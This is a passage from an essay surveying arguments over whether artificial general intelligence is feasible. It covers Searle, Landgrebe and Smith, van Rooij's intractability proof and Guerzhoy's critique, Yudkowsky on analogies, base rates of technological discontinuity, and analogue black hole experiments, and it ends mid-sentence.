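The conclusion of the luminous room argument would follow if all three axioms were true, but the third is false, even though the experiment with the magnet makes it look obvious. The Churchlands therefore showed that failing to see how one thing could produce another is a poor reason for believing that it cannot. They did not show, or claim to show, that syntax is enough for semantics. They doubted that traditional programs, which handle symbols one step at a time, would ever produce a mind, but they had more hope for machines with many simple units working at once, as neurons do.

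Searle had an answer to that too. He imagined a gymnasium full of people, each doing the job of one unit in such a network. None of them understands Chinese, so he thought the network would not understand it either. The Churchlands pointed out that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does. They also calculated that a gym on the scale of the brain would need about 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. Few of us have reliable intuitions about what a crowd of that size could do.

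### The brain as an existence proof

Many people think the human brain shows that artificial general intelligence is feasible, without the need for any analogy. In *AGI is far from inevitable*, an online discussion started by mpweiher, one commenter wrote that people are machines that follow the laws of physics, not magic. Another called humans an existence proof that language can be learned from much less text than language models need.

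An existence proof shows that something is possible by producing an example of it. Whether the brain is an example or only an analogy depends on the claim:

- **Some physical system can have general intelligence.** If minds are physical, the brain is an instance of this, and no resemblance to anything else is needed.
- **Some artificial system can have general intelligence.** The brain is not artificial, so this also requires the premise that how something came into existence does not limit what it can do. Few people would deny this of an exact copy of a brain, even one that somebody had assembled in a laboratory.
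- **Some computer can have general intelligence.** This requires the further premise that a computer can carry out whatever process makes the brain intelligent.

The brain is therefore excellent evidence that artificial general intelligence is feasible in principle, as long as "artificial system" includes artificial brains. It is much weaker evidence that a computer could have general intelligence. Anyone who already thinks the brain is a kind of computer will count it as an example of a computer that does. For everyone else, the step from brains to computers is an argument from analogy, which a critic can challenge by looking for a relevant difference between the two.

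In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues that there are three such differences between algorithms and living things, from bacteria upwards. First, a living cell continually makes its own parts and so has a goal of its own, which is to stay alive, whereas people give an algorithm its goals. Second, an organism's code and physical machinery are inseparable, whereas engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware. Third, organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and most problems are ill-defined, while an algorithm works in a "small world" of explicit, well-defined data. Jaeger concludes that true AGI is extremely unlikely within the current algorithmic framework, and predicts that if anyone ever creates it, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

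These differences are real, but general ability may not depend on them. Jaeger includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals" in his definition of general intelligence, so a system that could do any intellectual task it was given would not qualify if it never chose a task for itself, though it would meet a standard based on breadth of ability. His claim about ill-defined problems is a more serious objection, because people deal with such problems all the time, and a system that couldn't would lack an important part of human ability. That claim also has observable consequences, unlike Searle's claim about understanding.

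An existence proof also doesn't show how to build the thing. Another commenter in the online discussion observed that the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, too few to store everything an adult brain has learned. He inferred that the brain works "through scale alone" and that copying it in silicon might need only more scale. He is right that the genome cannot contain a lifetime of learning, since at two bits per base pair it holds about 750 megabytes, but that is plenty of room for principles that nobody has discovered yet. The brain's existence is evidence that general intelligence is possible, but he uses it to argue that present methods are enough.

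### From physics to computers

A principle from physics might supply the missing premise about computers. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a simple kind of machine, now called a Turing machine, can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following fixed rules. In 1985 Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that is finite in the relevant sense. He showed that a classical Turing machine could not simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he required, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

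Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out the argument for AGI that people base on this Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, and then reject it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over a time *t* according to the operator *U*(*t*) = e^(−i*Ht*/ħ), where *H* describes the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature.
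3. By the principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as accurately as you like. So nothing prevents a computer, in principle, from simulating a brain.

If the simulation received the same inputs as the brain, it would produce the same outputs, which is enough for general intelligence defined as a range of abilities. This would not satisfy Searle, who had already considered a simulated brain when he imagined the water pipes. He could accept all three steps and still deny that the simulation understood anything.

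In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object for other reasons. They point out that the principle is a conjecture about physics, and they think modern physics does not support it. They also point out that running the simulation would require the value of *H* and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with the brain. Nobody could measure all that. And they argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain could not predict the open world around it.

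The objection about measurement is strong against anybody who plans to build an AGI this way, but it is irrelevant to whether a computer could have general intelligence in principle. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, writing that simulability in principle is compatible with their claim that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice. The objection about prediction seems mistaken, because people cannot predict the open world very well either, and a machine that coped with it as well as an ordinary person does would have general intelligence.

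### An argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith also have an argument against AGI that does not depend on an analogy. They are strict materialists, but they argue that a computer can only run mathematical models and that nobody can make an adequate model of a complex system such as a person. They define a complex system as one that exchanges energy with its surroundings, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no fixed set of possible states.

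Their formal argument uses the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at a great many cases at once. They illustrate what happens when it is not with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round you have an even chance of multiplying your money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a single gambler who wins about half the time multiplies his money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, which is a loss of about 5% a round. If he starts with £100, then after 100 rounds with equal numbers of wins and losses he has about 52 pence, while the theoretical average over all gamblers is about £13,000. A few extremely lucky people hold nearly all of that money.

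Landgrebe and Smith connect this with how machines learn. A program that makes few mistakes on its training data will probably make few on new data if both come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up equally often in each. They argue that humans and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future will always include cases unlike those in the training data. Good performance in training therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on new cases, and they conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

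Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but its rules never change, so anyone can learn the odds from past rounds and write a program that simulates it. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not prevent learning. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is far simpler than real complex systems. Their argument has to rest on the claim that the world keeps changing in ways no model can capture, and the mathematics of ergodicity does not prove that claim.

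The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a machine would fail. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. On their own materialist view, then, a physical system can cope with such processes without a complete mathematical model of anything. They need a further reason why a machine could not do the same.

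### Impossible, or only impossible so far

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, wrote his reply to Landgrebe and Smith's book two years before this latest version of the argument. He distinguishes two possible meanings of their claim that people cannot model complex systems. The "Epistemic Cannot" means that nobody currently knows any mathematics for modeling such systems, while the "Logical Cannot" means that no such mathematics could exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the Logical Cannot, but Rapaport argues that they support only the Epistemic Cannot, often with hedges such as "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model.

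The halting problem, which Landgrebe and Smith cite themselves, is an example of a logical impossibility. Suppose you had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it would eventually stop. You could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so nobody can write a checker that works for every program. Rapaport complains that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. They do consider whether somebody might invent new mathematics, but say that it would have to be a bigger advance than calculus and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

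Rapaport also rejects the premise that an AGI would need a perfect model of the human brain. Human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI only has to fall within it. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that. Every useful model leaves things out, and he thinks this is often why it is useful. A hot-air balloonist, for example, does better to think about the temperature of the air than about its individual atoms.

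Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel had rejected that comparison in 2007, because well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion and no known law rules out AGI. Rapaport says that Landgrebe and Smith's argument is like ignoring rockets and claiming that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder can be long enough.

Rapaport's main objection still holds against the 2026 version. Landgrebe and Smith now write that they do not *think* the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes. They may be right, but this is a forecast about what mathematicians will achieve. Rapaport, for his part, found a gap in a proof that AGI is impossible, which leaves the possibility open but does not show that anybody could build one.

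### A theorem about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, with Guest and other colleagues, offers a formal proof, as Rapaport asked, but of a different claim. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and so that a program with human-like intelligence could exist, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They argue that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

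They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

P(*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in that situation. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and Dr Ingenia has to beat that by a small margin ε(*n*). The margin may shrink as the complexity *n* of the situations increases, but not too fast. Dr Ingenia only has to succeed with a reasonable probability.

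Van Rooij and her colleagues claim that even this easy-looking task is intractable, meaning that the work it requires grows explosively with *n*. At *n* = 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in a thousandth of a second if the task took *n*³ steps, but would need about 40 trillion years if it took 2ⁿ steps.

The proof is by contradiction, and uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved intractable, on the usual assumptions of the field. In the puzzle, you receive pairs of data, each with a question and a yes-or-no answer. You also have a promise that either some short program predicts every answer perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which. The proof goes like this:

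1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Run the method on data from the puzzle, and test the resulting program on fresh data.
3. If the program does better than guessing, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all fail, it almost certainly does not.
4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible. So Dr Ingenia has no such method.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a mistake in the proof, which he introduced with a parallel argument. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that you can replace human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well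 in 2012. You could also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is easy.

Searle could answer the luminous room by pointing to a difference between light and symbols. A similar answer would not work here, because every fact about human behaviour that the proof uses is also true of the photographs. Guerzhoy also identifies the faulty step, step 2, which the Churchlands could not do for Searle's argument to everyone's satisfaction. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, while the data in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern, including ones that nobody would ever produce, so the method might work perfectly on people and fail on the puzzle.

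Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner could exploit. For instance, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people seldom write random strings of letters. Guerzhoy notes that every practical learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The design of the network that learned ImageNet suited photographs. The theorem does not rule out a design that suits human behaviour, though there may not be one.

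Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, such as encrypting messages with a secret key, and that no machine could learn to predict the encrypted messages without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this failure would not be interesting, because no human observer could predict the messages without the key and the person's working either, and the problem might become easy if the data included them.

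The error also undermines the claim that, because Dr Ingenia works under ideal conditions, the real task must be at least as hard. Perfect data make Dr Ingenia's task easier, but having to learn arbitrary patterns can make it far harder. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Nobody has shown that a machine could learn human behaviour in a reasonable time, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

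## The case for models and base rates instead of analogies

Nobody has proved that AGI is impossible or that it is inevitable, so people keep comparing it with aircraft, rockets and brains. Some critics accept that these comparisons can explain an idea or make it memorable. But they think anyone who wants to know whether AGI is feasible should instead build a model of how it would work, or count how often similar projects have succeeded.

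### Likeness and function

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this case in *Failure by Analogy* (2008). He describes an alchemist who puts a lemon glaze on a lump of lead because gold is yellow, which does not turn the lead into gold. Inventors made a similar mistake when they built flying machines with flapping wings because birds fly by flapping theirs, and the machines did not fly. Yudkowsky advises suspicion of anyone who says their invention will do something because it resembles another thing that does it.

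He mainly criticized the common argument that neural networks were promising because they consist of many simple units working in parallel, as the human brain does. He asked why people did not compare them to an earthworm's brain instead. He thought the usual networks of the time resembled biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. Brains might owe their abilities to the long pressure of natural selection, and neurons might just be the material evolution had to work with.

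Yudkowsky suggests asking how shocked you could reasonably be if a prediction failed. Astronomers could reasonably be shocked to find Mercury in the orbit of Mars, because they have confirmed the theory behind their prediction very precisely. If someone expects house prices to rise next year only because they have not fallen for twenty years, a failed prediction should not shock them. He puts most analogies in the same group as the house-price prediction.

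He also points out that an aircraft would fly just as high if no bird had ever existed. The Wright brothers could explain why theirs would fly to somebody who had never seen a bird: the wings push air downwards, and this holds the machine up. In modern form, the relation is

lift = ½ × *ρ* × *v*² × *A* × *C*

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *A* the area of the wings, and *C* a number that depends on their shape and angle. The Wrights measured the effect of shape in a wind tunnel. They did take one of their central ideas, twisting the wings to keep the aircraft level, from watching birds, but they then tested it on kites and gliders. Birds gave them a hypothesis, and experiments gave them the evidence.

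People who predict AGI from computing power are in a weaker position. In Yudkowsky's example, someone estimates that 10¹⁷ signals pass between the brain's neurons each second, and expects a computer that performs as many operations per second to be intelligent. Yudkowsky asks this person to justify the figure without mentioning the brain. They cannot, because they have no theory connecting operations with intelligence.

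All this shows that an analogy does not guarantee its conclusion, which few people would deny, but it does not show that analogies deserve almost no weight. Newspapers on your neighbour's doorstep do not guarantee that the neighbour is away, but they are good evidence of it. A reader of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, objected that things often look alike because similar causes produced them. Someone who knows about lions has good reason to run from the first tiger they meet, because lions and tigers inherited their teeth and diet from common ancestors, along with their shape.

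Yudkowsky's low opinion of analogies is more convincing for machines than for animals, because aircraft and AI have no common ancestor. Neural networks are still an awkward example for him. They have since become the basis of the leading AI systems, so anyone who trusted the comparison with the brain in 2008 would have backed the right method. He had called the likeness a bad reason to expect success, and he could be right about that, since people can reach true conclusions for bad reasons. But if the likeness were weak evidence, it would also sometimes lead to a success like this one.

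### How people choose their comparisons

Brooks admits that he found his analogy after he had formed his beliefs. He reasonably says that it captures why he is uneasy with forecasts of human-level AI within a few decades. He also makes the much stronger claim that it justifies his beliefs. Turing claimed less for his atomic pile analogy and his other "recitations", since a recitation can produce belief whether or not it is evidence.

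Suppose that a well-read defender of AGI has a 95% chance of finding a historical case that seems to support the incremental claim if the claim is true, and also a 95% chance if it is false. Then

likelihood ratio = 0.95 / 0.95 = 1

This defender's aircraft example is therefore no reason to change your mind, and neither is a failure cited by a critic who could always have found one.

The problem remains even if past projects do contain some information. Suppose that steady improvement is either a good route to ambitious goals, in which case it succeeded in 50% of comparable projects, or a poor one, in which case it succeeded in 30%. Suppose also that the projects are independent of one another. What you should conclude from a success depends on how you came to hear of it:

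| What you learn | Chance if it is a good route | Chance if it is a poor route | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project, picked at random, succeeded | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| Somebody searched ten projects and found at least one success | 99.9% | 97.2% | 1.03 |
| Exactly seven of the ten succeeded | 11.7% | 0.9% | 13 |

A project chosen at random that turns out to have succeeded is modest evidence, but the same project is almost no evidence if an advocate went looking for a success. A full count of the ten projects is much stronger evidence than either, and it can count against the advocate. If only three had succeeded, for example, the ratio would be about 0.44.

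The order in which Brooks reached his views means that the existence of a fitting analogy should not count in his favour, but none of this refutes him.

People debating AI risk often seem to pick comparisons for their effect. Some who expect danger compare developing AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul you as an adult. They could have chosen a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee comparison is a good way to explain that a kind upbringing might not be enough, but it does not show that this is likely. Vivid comparisons also bring in assumptions that nobody has defended. If you call AI an alien, listeners may imagine a creature that shares no history with us, although developers train language models on human writing.

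These complaints are about risk, but both also apply to feasibility. Anyone who pictures a skyscraper trying to fly can see what is missing, and may assume that critics of AI have identified a missing part just as clearly. Anyone who pictures an aircraft already knows that the project succeeded. But comparisons about feasibility have the advantage that historians know the outcomes of many engineering projects, whereas nobody has ever dealt with an alien species. A sceptic about such comparisons can therefore ask for a fuller record instead of rejecting them all.

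### What defenders of analogies reply

One objection is that an unprecedented case may offer nothing better than analogies. People who give up analogies often extrapolate current trends instead. That also assumes the future will resemble the past in the relevant way, and the assumption can be harder to challenge because nobody has said what the resemblance is. This is a fair criticism of extrapolation, but it does not make analogies any stronger. Someone who has only analogies to go on should be less sure of the conclusion.

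Another reply is that people should pair analogies instead of abandoning them. One person brings the history of flight, another brings nuclear fusion, and they discuss which is closer to AI and why. This reduces cherry-picking, because each side has to compare its favourite case with a rival one. The discussion soon turns to a question about AI, such as whether more computing power can make up for a lack of understanding. The analogies have then helped locate the disagreement, but evidence about AI has to settle it.

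The first comment on *Failure by Analogy* asked whether Yudkowsky was just telling people to prefer better analogies, in which the things compared are alike in fundamental ways. He accepts something close to this, writing that if two processes have nearly identical internal structure, you may be able to almost prove results about one from the other. But he adds that a single difference can make any number of similarities worthless, since changing one bit of a program's input can change its entire output. That is true of some programs but not of most machines. An aircraft still flies after it is repainted, for example. To know whether a difference matters, you need to know what the outcome depends on, as philosophers' criteria of relevance also require.

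Defenders also complain that critics reject only the analogies they dislike. People who worry about AI are quick to say that it is not like Google Maps, and then compare it to a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky himself draws lessons about AI from the evolution of the human brain. The complaint has some force, but there is a good reason to reject the comparison with Google Maps: programmers wrote its rules, whereas a neural network acquires most of its behaviour in training. Critics should give reasons like this, and should look for them against their own analogies too. A critic's inconsistency, however, is no evidence that the comparison under attack is a good one.

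### Models

A model sets out the parts of a system and how they produce a result. For example, a simple formula uses an AI system's accuracy at each step to predict how long a task it can complete. When real systems did not fit the formula neatly, researchers could look for the reason and learn something about those systems. Researchers seldom learn as much when an analogy fails, because its author can usually say that the likeness was never meant to extend that far.

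But nobody has a model of this kind for AGI as a whole. It would have to specify which abilities general intelligence requires and what it takes to produce each one, and Deutsch, Goertzel and Kokotajlo disagree about both. Yudkowsky does not claim to have such a model either. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he says he would rather use causal reasoning to make "weak, vague predictions".

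Some models also depend on an analogy for their most important number. The estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second rests on a comparison between a computer and a brain, although it looks like an engineering figure. The number makes the comparison easier to test, since somebody can build the computer and see what it does. Until then, anyone who relies on the estimate should defend the comparison as they would any other analogy.

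### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of past cases, called a reference class. Forecasters use the term "outside view" for predicting from a base rate, because this method ignores most of the details of the new case. They contrast it with the inside view, which starts from those details.

*"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes experiments in which people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply estimated a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was when they said they had usually finished similar work. They would have made better predictions by ignoring their plans and asking when they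 finished last time.

Base rates work well here because each new essay resembles the earlier ones about as closely as they resemble one another. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky reserved the term "outside view" for such cases, where you can find out what happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing. He thought that picking analogies to support an argument was a different method, even with statistics added.

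The most ambitious attempt to supply base rates for AI came from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in past technologies and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Jumps of at least 100 years were classed as large.

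They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs. In 20 of the trends they found jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and in 15 they found large jumps. They called a jump robust if it was a clear break from an established trend and not one that might only reflect poor data. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. One of the ten events was the development of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosive power per unit of weight had risen from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 times that of TNT.

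The 32% figure is a biased estimate, because the researchers were looking for jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They had no formal procedure for choosing among these, and often dropped a case when they could not find data. They therefore describe their results as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately looked at 50 technologies and found 12 big discontinuities. If a third of those proved to be large and robust, as its author supposes, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

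The results also depend on what the researchers measured and which curve they expected it to follow. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If you assume that ship size grows linearly or exponentially, it was around 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of British warships had been growing faster and faster, and if you extend that curve instead, the *Great Eastern* was only about 11 to 13 years ahead. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a short message, but it transmitted so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

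Even with the data settled, there are several base rates to choose from. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives these figures for large, robust jumps:

| What you count | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one such jump | 32% |
| New data points that were such jumps | 1.4% |
| Average number of such jumps per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Share of a trend's total progress that came from such jumps, on average | 14% |

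A writer can make sudden progress in AI sound likely by quoting the first figure, or unlikely by quoting the third. The figures measure different things, so a forecaster has to say which is relevant to AI. Neither of the two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress, though Grace cautions that two trends are not very many.

The study did not examine whether AGI is feasible. Every trend in it records what people managed to do, so an ambition that nobody has achieved could not appear as a failure. Its cases also differ in whether the jump came from a new principle or from steady improvement, which is the point that matters most for the incremental claim. Nuclear weapons relied on a physical process that earlier explosives did not use. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for years when one crossed the Atlantic without stopping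 in 1919. Earlier aircraft did not have the range, so those years of improvement reached the record for Atlantic crossings all at once, and the new record was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace lists how often a "new kind of thing" causes a discontinuity as an open question.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky gave the name "reference class tennis" to a dispute in which each side picks the class that suits it. His example in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* is about whether AI will one day improve itself so quickly that it transforms the world. A LessWrong user called taw put this idea in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had always been wrong. The economist Robin Hanson put it in a class with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. After each of these, growth became much faster:

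- Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.
- The population of human hunters doubled about every 230,000 years.
- The population of farmers doubled about every 860 years.
- The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years.

Hanson extended the pattern and estimated that the economy would double every week or two after the next transition. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class, he would pick one containing the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that their class was the right one.

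People can also choose analogies to support either side of the debate over feasibility. A defender of AGI can cite abilities that nature had first and engineers later reproduced, such as flight, or things that critics wrongly said computers would never do. A critic can cite technologies that have been expected for decades and still haven't arrived, such as fusion power, or confident predictions by AI researchers that failed, such as Simon's and Minsky's. Those failures, though, are a reason to doubt new predictions about when AGI will arrive, not whether it is feasible.

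Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single statistic. In his comments on the essay, he suggested examining the general terms on each side, such as "growth" or "intelligence", to see what each leaves out, how ambiguous it is, and how well it has served those who used it before. Yudkowsky preferred to remove the labels, list the events, and ask how much they imply about the new case. He thought the inference from the invention of farming to self-improving AI then looked very weak. Both procedures are sensible ways of judging relevance, as one would for an analogy.

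*Multitudinous outside views* points out that you cannot count similar events until you have decided what makes events similar. Combining several reference classes by intuition doesn't help much. If one class gives a 10% chance of success and another gives 70%, you can get any answer in between by changing their weights. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo complains that people use the good reputation of reference class forecasting to support methods that have not earned it. One such method is adding up several views with weights chosen by intuition, which he admits he sometimes did himself. Base rates got much of their good reputation from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, and Kokotajlo says that this method is not a lesson from those tournaments.

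Choosing a reference class therefore takes the same judgement as choosing an analogy, but anyone who then counts the cases in it has to include the failures. Fixing the class before looking up the outcomes also keeps them from picking only the successes. The history of flight is one case from a class that nobody seems to have counted, which is why Kokotajlo wanted a study of other attempts to build what nature already had.

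Such a study would still have to deal with unfinished projects. Suppose that, of twenty ambitious goals, people reached eight by improving existing methods and six by finding a new principle, and have not yet reached the other six, which include fusion power and AGI. Steady improvement succeeded in 40% of cases (8 of 20) if the unreached goals count as failures, and in 57% (8 of 14) if they are left out.

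## Whether evidence about one system can confirm a claim about another

People who compare AI with aircraft or rockets can agree on every fact about those machines and still disagree about how those facts bear on AGI. Some treat a success or failure in another field as evidence about AGI. Others think it can only make a hypothesis plausible, and that the evidence has to come from AI itself.

Joseph Priestley's work on electricity shows the difference between making a claim plausible and confirming it. A hollow charged shell has no electrical influence on anything inside it, just as a hollow shell of even density exerts no gravitational pull on anything inside it. Because gravity weakens with the square of the distance, Priestley suggested in 1769 that the electrical force does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as an argument for plausibility, because many other laws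 fitted what people knew, and the analogy picked out one that deserved attention. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb later confirmed the law by measuring the force between charged objects.

In Bayesian terms, evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, given background knowledge *K*, if

P(*H* | *E* and *K*) > P(*H* | *K*)

The increase in probability may be tiny, so confirmation can fall far short of proof. But showing only that AGI is plausible would add little to the debate, because companies already spend billions trying to build it and hardly anyone still needs persuading that the idea deserves investigation.

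### Facts that people already know

Everyone in the debate knows that aircraft fly. This fact is already part of the background knowledge *K*, so adding it again does not change the probability of AGI. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and it applies to most arguments from analogy because they rely on familiar facts rather than new ones.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to any rule that lets you raise your confidence without new evidence, and a simple bet shows why. Suppose you give AGI a 50% chance today, and under your rule you will raise this to 65% tomorrow after considering an analogy with aircraft. Today you consider £50 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if AGI arrives, so you sell one to a friend. Tomorrow you consider £65 fair, so you buy it back, losing £15 whether or not AGI ever arrives.

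However, people do not work out everything that follows from what they know. You might walk past the newspapers on your neighbour's doorstep for days before it occurs to you that the neighbour could be away. Some Bayesians therefore let people revise their starting probabilities when they notice a connection. This seems reasonable, but these Bayesians give no rule for how much to revise, so a defender and a critic of AGI can each revise as much as they like.

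An experiment on a source system avoids the problem, because nobody knows the result beforehand. Physicists have run such experiments on laboratory analogues of black holes, and philosophers have argued at length about whether the results can confirm claims about black holes themselves.

### Black holes and moving fluids

In 1975 Stephen Hawking published a calculation predicting that black holes give off faint thermal radiation. In a rough picture, pairs of particles constantly appear in empty space and vanish. If a pair appears at a black hole's horizon, the boundary beyond which light cannot escape, one particle may fall in while the other gets away.

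Nobody has detected this radiation. Its temperature falls as the black hole's mass rises, and a black hole as heavy as the Sun would have a temperature of only about 0.00000006 kelvin. The microwave radiation that fills space is at 2.7 kelvin and would mask the black hole's radiation. Smaller black holes would be hotter, but Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, point out that nobody has found one small enough for its radiation to be detected, and that making one in a laboratory currently seems impossible.

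There is also a reason to doubt the calculation, known as the trans-Planckian problem. Gravity stretches the outgoing waves so much that, if you trace them back to the horizon, their wavelengths become shorter than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists expect the theories that Hawking used to break down at that scale.

In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying sound in a moving fluid instead. Imagine water draining from a bath, with a loudspeaker below the plughole. If the water runs down faster than sound can travel up through it, no sound gets out. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, because it is mute. With a suitable flow, the equations for sound have the same form as those for light near a black hole. The factor

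*c*² − *v*²

appears in both. In the fluid, *c* is the speed of sound and *v* the speed of the flow. For a black hole of mass *M*, *c* is the speed of light and *v*² is 2*GM*/*r*, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *r* the distance from the centre. The horizon is where *v* equals *c*.

The fluid calculation also has a version of the trans-Planckian problem. It treats the fluid as continuous, but the sound waves, traced back to the horizon, become shorter than the gaps between atoms. If a real fluid emits the predicted sound anyway, the failure of that assumption does not invalidate the prediction, at least in fluids.

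Jeff Steinhauer reported such an effect in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (2015). He used a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave like a single quantum object. *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature* (2018), by Steinhauer and three colleagues, describes a later version with 8,000 rubidium atoms in a laser beam. The condensate flows over a step and speeds up until it moves faster than sound. The experimenters looked for correlations between sound waves on the two sides of the horizon, which would reveal the separated partners, and compared their strength with the predicted temperature. Nobody could do this with a real black hole, because no signal comes back from inside.

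Physicists still describe the results differently. *Gravitational Waves and Black Hole perturbations in Acoustic Analogues* (2024) accepts the correlations as a sign of the Hawking effect but calls confirmation of spontaneous emission "still pending". *Analogue black hole merger in a polariton condensate* (2026) says analogue experiments have demonstrated the validity and "even the universality" of Hawking radiation.

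In *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), Karim Thébault distinguishes two kinds of validity that an experimenter has to establish. A result is internally valid if it reveals something true about the system in the laboratory, and externally valid if it also bears on the systems the experimenter cares about. Even a flawless measurement of a condensate does not establish external validity.

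### How the result could confirm

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, argue that a dumb hole can provide evidence about black holes. They rely on a condition *X* that would affect both systems, rather than on the matching equations, which two unrelated systems could share by coincidence. Here, *X* is that physics at extremely short wavelengths makes no significant difference to the radiation. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold had calculated that, under certain assumptions, this holds for a wide range of possible short-wavelength physics.

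If *X* is true, both predictions are more trustworthy. Detecting the sound therefore raises the probability of *X*, which raises the probability that black holes radiate. Dardashti and his co-authors compare this with experiments on the Earth's core, in which researchers heat iron and squeeze it between diamonds. Nobody has visited the core, but there are good reasons to think that iron behaves there as it does under the same conditions in the laboratory.

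Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Let *X* have a probability of 0.5, and let the other probabilities be:

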